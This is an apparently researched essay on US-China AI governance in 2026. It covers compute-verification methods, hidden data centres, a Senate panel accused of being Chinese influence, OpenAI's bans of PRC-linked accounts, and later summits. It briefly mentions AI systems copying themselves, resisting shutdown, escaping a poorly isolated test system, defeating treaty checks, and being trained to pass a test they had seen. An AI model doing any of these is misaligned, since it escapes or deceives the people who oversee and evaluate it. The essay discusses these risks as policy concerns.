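In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that a country uses its declared chips as it says it does, and checking that it has no large undeclared collections of chips. They propose six largely independent methods: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

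Several verification methods could work together. Inspectors might rerun a small sample of a data center's declared work on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They could then use power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. If it did not, the owner would have to explain the rest.

Governments could start soonest with whistleblowers, interviews and spies, because these need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and, in China especially, whether they dare to speak up. The technical methods would depend less on people's willingness to speak up, but they are unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around them until research makes substantial progress.

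Other researchers agree. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools a treaty needs most are still in research and development. These include meters built into chips, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a network device that would record the data passing between a data center and the outside world, but the device is still a schematic design. IFP reports that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification.

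### Hidden data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory think hidden computers would be an agreement's first point of failure. New chips are easier to track because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could in principle follow each chip from the factory to a data center.

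The chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, because Epoch's catalogue of large data centers covers only about 15 per cent of the chips.

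Satellites can find large data centers. One with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a data center. If a country is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

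How much harm a hidden site could do depends on where the limit is. If its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 calculations in about three days and 10^25 in a month, but 10^27 would take eight years, or about ten months with 100,000 chips. Current methods might therefore be good enough for the most lenient limits, at least until developers learn to achieve the same results with less computation, but they are far from good enough for the strictest.

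Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study that used public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also acknowledge that they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, or what either would do after catching the other cheating. In the two-country game, detecting cheating helps only if the other side can respond before the cheater gains a lead.

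*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips, because secret data centers seem very hard to find. It adds that a highly capable AI might find ways to defeat the checks. That is a good reason to set up verification early.

Governments could practise verification on export controls, the rules that keep advanced chips out of China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server in a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method can show that a chip is not where its owner says it is, but it can't show what the chip is doing. The paper suggests that methods tested on exports could later support a treaty.

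A treaty would also need other countries to take part. IFP cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips it accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. Inspectors who visited only American and Chinese data centers would have missed those chips.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that the two countries could check through human oversight, mathematical proofs or the computers themselves. It says that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

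For now, the agreements that are easiest to check are also the bluntest. An inspector can tell whether a large data center is switched off much more easily than whether a running one is training something dangerous. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it. People who want a complete halt may not mind, but a government that hopes to allow cancer research while preventing superintelligence needs technology that does not yet exist.

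### Agreements with less to gain from cheating

Some agreements need much less checking because a country gains very little by breaking them. If a country scored 3 instead of 10 for racing alone in the two-country game, neither country would gain by cheating while the other held back, even with no risk of catastrophe.

The 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons is probably like this. A government that let AI decide whether to launch them would react a little faster, but would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake. AI offers larger advantages elsewhere in an army. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 to keep people in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work.

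Sanders wanted red lines for dangerous AI behaviour, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. Companies can easily promise to forbid such behaviour because none of them wants it, but they would find the promise harder to keep because developers do not choose the behaviour and may not notice it. A red line would need tests that both countries accept and an agreement about what a company must do when its model fails one.

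Incident alerts require less of rivals than limits do. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American proposal had left out the dispute over chip exports. That omission probably made agreement easier.

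An early warning would be valuable if an AI agent escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other. But to give that warning, a government would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its rival. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing to other countries until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. If an AI escaped quietly, other countries might have no similar way to find out.

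### What safety research gives away

Xue's proposal for safe zones was mostly about joint safety research, and critics worry that such research would help China build more powerful AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good precedent for their concern. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer. OpenAI then used it to turn a program that predicts text into ChatGPT, and it became one of the most commercially important techniques in the field.

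The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends "limited and strategic sharing" of information about new threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous AI abilities. Governments would discuss the more sensitive subjects, and experts would discuss the rest in unofficial meetings. Carnegie thinks both countries have useful experience, but notes that research on the safety of the most advanced AI is much newer in China, so at first more technical knowledge would probably flow from the United States to China than the other way.

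Rivals can cooperate on safety without sharing model weights, and the risk depends on what they do share. If one developer reports that an agent escaped through a badly isolated test system, others can learn what to fix, and the report does little to make their models smarter. A test for whether a model can help design a pathogen is more sensitive, since someone might learn from the questions which steps matter. A developer that had seen the test could also train a model to pass it. Methods that make agents reliable are the most sensitive, because armies want them too.

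Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. Verification seems especially suitable. If American engineers designed an inspection device in secret, China would suspect a back door and refuse to install it, so both countries have to understand how it works. The research would be useful even without a treaty, because companies could use the same tools to check that their chips and models are secure.

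However, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access, security and relative advantage could disrupt any US-China discussion of AI safety. An inspector with enough access to a data center to rule out cheating might also be able to steal from it. Baker and colleagues therefore want methods that confirm a claim without revealing the model, data or code behind it. IFP describes one possibility, an AI inspector that reads the confidential material, reports only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then has its memory erased. Both countries would have to trust that AI, and they would face Krueger's problem of telling what its goals are.

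## Was the panel part of a Chinese influence campaign?

In April, most critics accused Sanders of bad judgement. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (18 May 2026) went further, calling the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" that foreigners had waged against American AI for years. Sam Lyman wrote the paper for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, where he is head of research.

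An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its proxies to shape opinion or policy abroad, often while hiding who is behind it. To show that the panel was part of one, Lyman would need evidence that the Chinese state or a proxy suggested the event, paid for it, picked the guests or told them what to say, and he offers none. He describes three streams of foreign influence and writes that whether they "formally coordinate" is a question for the tax authorities, the intelligence agencies and those who enforce the law on foreign agents. If nobody knows whether the three were connected, it is hard to see how the panel could be the culmination of a single campaign.

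Lyman and the politicians who cite him conflate four claims: that Chinese state media publicise opposition to American data centers, that covert accounts from China have posted about electricity prices and tariffs, that foreign-linked money reaches American activist groups, and that Sanders hosted two people with Chinese state posts. There is some truth in all four, but only the last, which nobody disputes, concerns the panel.

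### What the accusers wrote about the panel

Lyman's evidence about Xue and Zeng consists of their appearances in Chinese state media. Zeng wrote a 2022 op-ed for China Daily that used one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogans, and the state broadcaster CGTN gave him a long interview in May 2025. CGTN also interviewed Xue, on 20 February 2025, and summarised him as saying that American chip restrictions were counterproductive. That interview took place fourteen months before the panel, not less than three months before, as Lyman writes. Lyman also says Xue took the same position on export controls at the panel, but the only words he quotes from Xue's remarks there are about the "inaccurate narrative" of a race and "safe zones" for cooperation, not chips.

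These appearances show that the Chinese government is comfortable with both men speaking to foreigners, which was already clear from their posts. They don't show that the government sent either man. Lyman missed a more relevant example, Zeng's "Better slow than sorry" article in China Daily two months before the panel. Even that is weak evidence of a plot against American AI, since Xue has warned Chinese readers about loss of control too.

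On 10 June Tom Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas, asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche to investigate foreign efforts to obstruct American data centers. He mentions the panel in two sentences of his letter, where he describes two of the panelists as "Chinese government affiliates" and points out that one of them works at Tsinghua, which hosts defence laboratories. Just before this, he writes that foreign-funded charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups. He doesn't claim that Beijing arranged the event or that any of this money paid for it, though a hurried reader could easily conclude that some did.

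OpenAI published its findings on Chinese influence operations the same day. They do not mention Sanders, the panel or existential risk.

Michael Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), accused Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of giving China "unwitting assistance". This charge is much milder than Lyman's, because someone can unwittingly help a rival even if the rival has done nothing. Rosen thought OpenAI's findings made Sanders's efforts look "even more reprehensible", but he conceded that Beijing's campaign seemed to have had little effect.

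Lance Gooden (2026), a Republican congressman from Texas, and five colleagues wrote to Blanche on 21 July to ask whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. They did not mention Sanders or the panel.

Cotton and Gooden both relied on Lyman's report. So did Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing in early June, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Most of the accusation therefore goes back to one think tank, although it looks as though several investigators reached it independently. The institute's interactive site, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, still lists "2 of 4" Chinese-affiliated panelists among its headline figures.

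### What Chinese state media published

The evidence about state media is easy to check because the outlets published under their own names. Lyman cites an October 2025 CGTN video that blamed data centers for a jump in American energy prices, and a March 2026 China Daily article headlined "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing". In April the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, wrote that American data centers faced a "difficult birth". He also cites RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which promoted campaigns to ban data centers in four states.

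Lyman writes that Chinese outlets warn Americans about data centers while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own data centers. He thinks "the asymmetry is what gives the operation away". It is good evidence of hypocrisy and of a motive. But state media exist to make their own country look good and its rivals look bad, so one would expect the asymmetry with or without a special campaign against American AI.

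Their effect on Americans was probably small. WIRED pointed out that American and other international outlets had published a great many stories on the same subjects. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy cited by Domino Theory, thought Chinese outlets were probably exploiting stories that already existed in the United States, not starting them. Darren Linvill, who helps run a center at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR that Chinese state media seemed much more interested in promoting Chinese data centers than in attacking American ones, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

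The items Lyman lists from these outlets are mainly about electricity bills. Sanders covers that subject in his moratorium bill, but he did not hold the panel to discuss it. None of the items is about extinction or loss of control, except perhaps some of Zeng's own writing on AI risk.

### The accounts that OpenAI banned

The best evidence of covert activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. The operators wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so they used VPNs to hide their location.

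OpenAI named one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power stations bid to be available when demand is highest. They wanted to say that AI was pushing up the price and that households would pay. Fake accounts on X then posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though they were trying to turn Americans against data centers.

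The same operators also harassed Chinese dissidents abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They had it polish internal reports on how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and avoid detection.

The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Its operators told ChatGPT to draw only Trump and leave out Xi. They used terms common in China's police system, and one called his accounts a "water army", Chinese slang for people who flood the internet with coordinated comments. OpenAI could not establish which organisation they worked for. It linked the cluster to fake accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, though OpenAI's models had not written those posts.

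Most of the operation's posts that OpenAI identified got little or no visible response. The company put the activity in Category One, the lowest of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means that the posts stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's investigations and devised the scale, told reporters that the debate about data centers "existed already" and that the operation had tried to interfere in it without any sign of success.

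OpenAI still considered the findings important because they showed Chinese operators testing which complaints about American AI would spread. That concern is reasonable, since somebody in China paid people to pose as Americans worried about their electricity bills, and the next attempt may be more effective. But nothing OpenAI described concerned the possibility that people could lose control of AI. OpenAI did not report any Chinese effort to promote the panel's message, though one could have gone undetected.

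X announced a larger discovery on 27 August. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), the platform had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 were posting about American AI and energy policy. Renée DiResta, who studied such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, complained in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that politicians were already talking as if all 200,000 accounts had posted on those subjects. She noted that X had not disclosed how many people saw the posts or whether the 200 accounts formed a campaign of their own. Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

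Such networks normally get little engagement. DiResta says that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and gives the example of six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American elections. They produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 per cent, got no likes.

These efforts can't explain the size of the opposition. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points in about half a year. Social media analysts at Graphika followed the online debate for a year and concluded that Americans were leading it. They found no large or organised campaign they could trace to a foreign state. They did find some Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that posted AI-generated pictures against data centers and may have existed only to make money.

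### Foreign money and the Singham network

The claim about foreign money is strongest in the case of Neville Roy Singham, an American who sold his software consultancy, Thoughtworks, for $785 million in 2017 and moved his business operations to Shanghai. Fox News calculated that he then put $285 million into six American nonprofits, partly through shell companies. In 2023 the *New York Times* traced a network of groups he funds on four continents and called it "a global web of Chinese propaganda". The groups include the People's Forum in New York, a think tank called Tricontinental, and CodePink, an anti-war organisation that his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded. CodePink has received up to a quarter of its budget from the network. It once strongly criticised Beijing's human rights record but later softened its position.

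Some of these groups do campaign against data centers. In January 2026 CodePink published an article against two Meta data centers, in Louisiana and Wyoming, and presented the fight as part of opposing a "new Cold War on China". In a second report, in June, Lyman counted 21 campaigns against data centers in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which he calls the network's political arm. Tricontinental's record is less relevant because most of the work Lyman cites, beginning in November 2021, attacks American controls on chip exports, not data centers.

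Whether the Chinese government pays for any of this is less certain than Cotton suggests. Lyman's main evidence is a charge sheet from Delhi police, who investigated a news site that Singham had funded and accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster". A charge sheet sets out what the police hope to prove in court. By the end of his report, Lyman describes the payments as "judicially identified" as Chinese, as if a judge had ruled on them. Cotton then told the attorney general that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the paymaster, but neither he nor Lyman cited a court ruling.

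Such a ruling still wouldn't connect Singham to the panel. Lyman doesn't report that Singham paid Sanders, the four speakers or their organisations, or that anyone in the network helped plan the event.

The other donors Lyman names are not Chinese. They include Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and Alan Parker, who is British. Lyman writes that they and other foreign donors have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy, but that covers all kinds of causes over many years. He also cites the American Energy Institute's finding that 12 groups opposing data centers had received $39 million from foreign donors. That is about 2 per cent of $2 billion, and it counts all their gifts to those groups, whatever the purpose. The Wyss Foundation told Fox News that its grants to the organisations in the report were "for completely unrelated issues".

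The chain Lyman considers his cleanest starts with a $1,255,000 grant from the Wyss Foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform in 2024. In December 2025, Americans for Financial Reform and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter calling for a national moratorium on data centers. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their moratorium bill 107 days later, which Lyman considers suspiciously quick. But Stoll reported that Sanders had proposed a moratorium that December, and it is not unusual for a bill to follow a letter from groups that the senator agrees with. Food & Water Watch, which organised the letter, was certainly coordinating a campaign, but it did so in public, as lobbying groups across the political spectrum do.

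This chain connects to the panel only through Sanders, who held the panel a month after introducing the bill, and the discussion was about a different danger from AI. The Swiss grant does not explain why Xue and Zeng appeared on screen.

Lyman also attributes local results to foreign funding, including at least 54 moratoriums in towns and counties and a fall in support for new data centers in Virginia, from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in April 2026. But Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and its residents may have formed their views from living near them.

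### The accusers' own interests

The people who made the accusation also had interests in the outcome. Before joining the institute, Lyman was a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Scott Bessent, who had attacked the panel two days beforehand. Before that he was public policy director at Riot Platforms, which the institute describes as "a digital assets and AI infrastructure company". The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing, including AI. In his report, Lyman calls for the public to see who is "bankrolling" campaigns on AI policy, but does not name the institute's own donors.

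OpenAI needs data centers and was a target of one of the campaigns it exposed. X's owner, Elon Musk, has his own AI business. AI industry groups had been making the same accusation against China in early June, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). The industry also pays for its own messages. Domino Theory describes a campaign by Build American AI, a nonprofit with links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir, that paid influencers to praise AI and stir up fear of China, often without viewers realising the videos were political.

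These interests don't make the accusers wrong, any more than Xue's state posts make him wrong about safety. OpenAI's account is credible partly because it reports a result that weakens the industry's case. Lyman's account deserves more caution because his conclusion goes well beyond his evidence, in the direction his institute would like.

Loose accusations can also hurt innocent people. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who was developing a huge data center in Utah, used a graphic from Lyman's report in a video about foreign influence on opponents of his project. He also told Fox News that his team had found "two cells" working for the Chinese government in the state. One was a small consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. The other, Alliance for a Better Utah, had an income of about $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years, according to tax documents NPR checked. Both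 groups denied the charge, and Michigan Public reports that O'Leary did not respond to NPR's requests for comment.

Several groups in Lyman's report told the *Washington Post* that they had no Chinese funding or involvement. Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Singham and Evans did not respond when Fox News asked them about it. A week earlier, in his office's statement on the US-China talks, Sanders had described the panel as a meeting of "leading American and Chinese scientists".

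Some conservatives disliked the accusation too. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at AEI, which published Rosen's article, thought it was bad politics to tell the many Americans who dislike AI that the Communist Party had paid for their opinions.

### What the foreign agents law requires

Cotton and Gooden both raised the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 largely because of Nazi propaganda. The act allows people to argue for a foreign government's position, but anyone who does political work in the United States for a "foreign principal" must register with the Justice Department, report their activities and income from that work, and label the material they distribute. A foreign principal can be a government, a party, a company or a private person abroad. Political work includes trying to change the opinions of American officials or the public on policy. Deliberately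 failing to register can bring up to five years in prison.

Someone is a foreign government's agent only if they act at its order or request, or under its direction or control. Agreeing with it is not enough. "Request" could be read broadly, but in 1982 a federal appeals court, ruling on an Irish republican fundraising group, held that it means something between a command and a plea. So CodePink need not register as a foreign agent if it campaigns against a data center because its members hate data centers, even if the Chinese government welcomes the campaign. It probably must register if it campaigns because someone acting for the Chinese government told it to.

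Sanders hosted the panel, and inviting foreign experts to speak does not make a senator their agent. He could be a foreign agent if a Chinese official had asked him to hold the event and he had agreed to do it on China's behalf. A separate law makes it a crime for members of Congress to work as foreign agents, and in 2024 a jury convicted Senator Bob Menendez of conspiring to do so for Egypt. Prosecutors in that case had cash, gold bars and a record of favours as evidence, and nobody has produced anything comparable about Sanders.

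The law is less clear about Xue and Zeng. Given their positions, someone in the Chinese government probably knew they would be addressing an audience at the US Capitol. But permission to speak would not make them agents without an order or something close to it, and there is no evidence that Beijing gave them instructions. FARA also covers work within the United States, and both men were in China. It exempts genuine academic and scientific activity, though not when the activity becomes political advocacy.

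FARA applies to open lobbying as well as secret lobbying, so advertising the event and streaming it live would not have protected anyone who was a foreign agent. The openness is more relevant to whether the panel was manipulation. People who read a comic strip about electricity prices from an X account posing as an American had no way of knowing that a Chinese contractor had posted it, so they could not consider the author's motives. Anyone who watched the panel could look up Xue's and Zeng's jobs, as Fox News had done before the discussion began.

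### Investigations up to December 2026

The Justice Department did investigate Singham. According to Schaper in *American Socialists' Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation*, Fox News reported on 29 June that a federal grand jury in Manhattan had subpoenaed his financial records, and the department confirmed the investigation to the Daily Wire. In July the CBS News reporters Lynch and Jacobs (2026) wrote in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* that the case began with possible violations of FARA and grew into a criminal tax investigation of whether Singham had moved money unlawfully through nonprofits he controls and lied on their tax forms. An article on a Republican senator's website, *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026), adds allegations of wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering.

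The House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed the People's Forum on 21 July for its contracts with foreign entities and its communications with Singham, according to Gothamist. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said his committee would continue to look into Chinese influence on the data center debate.

By early December 2026, Singham did not appear to have been charged, and neither the Justice Department nor Congress appeared to have opened an inquiry into the panel itself. The investigation into Singham could still produce important evidence about who pays for American activism. But a conviction for tax fraud would provide little evidence about whether China directs the network, and none about Sanders's choice of guests.

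Gooden had also introduced a bill in 2025 that would make think tanks and nonprofits disclose large gifts from foreign governments and political parties, according to his office. It would not cover a gift from a private Swiss donor. Lyman wants a broader law that covers all foreign money in policy advocacy. That seems sensible whatever one thinks of data centers, since voters can judge a campaign better when they know who pays for it. Such a law would have revealed nothing about the panel unless foreign money had helped pay for it.

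### What Beijing can gain from an open event

A better version of the charge doesn't depend on secret payments. Moolenaar came close to it when he said that the Communist Party "exploits our openness" to divide Americans. If Beijing can decide which Chinese experts are free to speak abroad and what will damage their careers, it doesn't have to tell Xue what to say. A Chinese scholar who wants cooperation on AI safety can accept a senator's invitation, but one who wants to tell Americans how the Party uses AI to watch dissidents would be taking a serious risk. So even if the panelists were sincere, the audience heard a selection of Chinese opinion that suited the Chinese government. American critics of China aren't given a similar hearing in Beijing.

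This argument is persuasive, though limited. Xue told an American audience that talk of a race was inaccurate, while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with American ones. If Americans believed him and relaxed, China would benefit. Lyman could have argued this without claiming that the panel was the culmination of anything.

But it is a reason to question Chinese guests harder, not to think the warning about AI is false. Tegmark and Krueger made most of the argument for the danger, and it would be just as strong or weak without Xue and Zeng. The selection also matters less for questions that outsiders can investigate, such as whether AI agents resist being switched off. Few Americans can check what Chinese laboratories are planning, so Xue's account of China's intentions deserves the most suspicion.

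How much Beijing gains also depends on how Americans respond. It would gain most if the United States alone slowed down, but Sanders had introduced his moratorium bill a month before Xue and Zeng spoke, so they can't have talked him into it. The panel called for countries to act together, which would also slow China if it kept its word.

Lyman accepts that the US and China may one day have to negotiate on AI safety. Until then, he writes, an honest conversation requires "filtering any foreign influence". American negotiators would then not learn what Chinese experts think until the talks had begun.

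## What Congress, Washington and Beijing did after the panel

Krueger suggested to the panel that the two governments could be brought to talk about the danger of AI, saying that Washington had never tried asking Beijing to stop. Tegmark implied that political support for acting on the danger was growing, joking that alarm now stretched from Sanders to Steve Bannon. By December 2026 the governments were talking, but not about stopping. More politicians were alarmed, though few wanted a deal with China.

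### Three requests to Trump and Xi

On 11 May, days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Bernie Sanders's office published a statement calling on the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour. Sanders also wanted them to ensure that AI models are "safe and effective", the standard American law sets for medicines, and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

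The first of these requests is far easier than the treaty. A few researchers could start on it over a video link. The treaty would require each government to give up something many of its officials see as a source of power, and to check that the other had done the same.

The official accounts of the summit suggest that AI was a minor subject. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year of farm goods and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market, but does not mention AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), a transcript of his 15 May press briefing, does not mention it either. Wang named eight fields, including tourism, in which the two countries would have more exchanges.

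Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in reply to a question that the two leaders had discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that this confirmed what Bessent had already said.

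Sanders got very little of what he had asked for. Neither government announced a role for scientists or mentioned red lines. The closest thing to his request for safe models was Bessent's "protocol", which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* describes as a way to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. That would help against deliberate misuse, but the panel had been worried about models that do harm even when their makers are trying to use them properly.

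Nobody announced progress on a treaty, although an agreement to talk could lead to one. Reagan's negotiators began talks with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles in November 1981, six years before the INF Treaty. If AI talks took as long, they would produce a treaty in 2032, and Krueger expects superintelligence by 2031.

### The September summit in Washington

The dialogue took four months to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, planned for 24 September. The talks would be the first between the US and China on AI under the Trump administration.

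The two countries' economic officials met on 20 September and discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of trade consultations. The people discussing AI safety were therefore also bargaining over tariffs, whereas Sanders had in mind a meeting of scientists.

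Xi's visit went ahead. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House announced that the US and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The dialogue is named for "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. It covers AI in general and is not a negotiation about the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's announcement from the next day, which refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference in terms has no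 practical effect here, but it would in a treaty that banned one kind of AI and allowed the rest.

The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. On 28 September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Guo had also spoken in May of promoting both AI's development and its governance, whereas Sanders wanted talks that would slow AI down.

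The incident channel is the most useful result, but its value depends on details that neither government has published. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

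A hotline between Washington and Beijing would be of little use without fast incident reporting within both countries. Sanders's office says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, the American government could not have used a hotline to warn China during that time, because the company itself had not noticed the breach. Even after a company notices, California's law gives it 15 days to report most serious incidents, and those reports go to the state government.

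### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, it will be the first official step towards Sanders's request for safe models, though each country could learn from the other's tests without accepting any limit on what it builds.

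According to the same article, when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he went further and opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

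Trump is certainly an obstacle to a treaty, but it isn't clear that Xi is ready for one either. Xi did not publicly offer to limit anything that Chinese companies are building. His words are consistent with real concern about safety, but also with self-interest, since China is behind and has more to gain from rules that slow the country that is ahead. An American president could try to find out which it is by proposing a specific limit and seeing how Xi responds.

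The meeting's main result on AI was the understanding that people should stay in charge of its military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two different descriptions of it that Bessent gave on television the next day. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The second version would allow a drone to choose targets by itself as long as a person had ordered the operation, but the first would not. Udinmwen reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work, so nobody outside the two governments can say which version they agreed on.

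This is the closest the two governments have come to a red line. But officials drew it, not scientists, and it restricts how armies use AI, while the red lines Sanders wanted would restrict how AI systems themselves behave.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging despite this friction. Bessent saw no contradiction, telling his interviewer that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Sanders had told reporters much the same in April, when Bessent was among his loudest critics.

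The friendliness may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to strain it. Bessent had said the summit would advance the new dialogue, but AsiaOne's account of his post-summit interview mentions no exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

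### Why the governments began to talk

The panel almost certainly did not start these talks. Biden and Xi had agreed to discuss AI in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Reuters reported before the Beijing summit that Trump's team wanted to start a dialogue and set up a formal channel on AI to avoid accidental conflict. Sanders also told the panel that he had already read about the talks.

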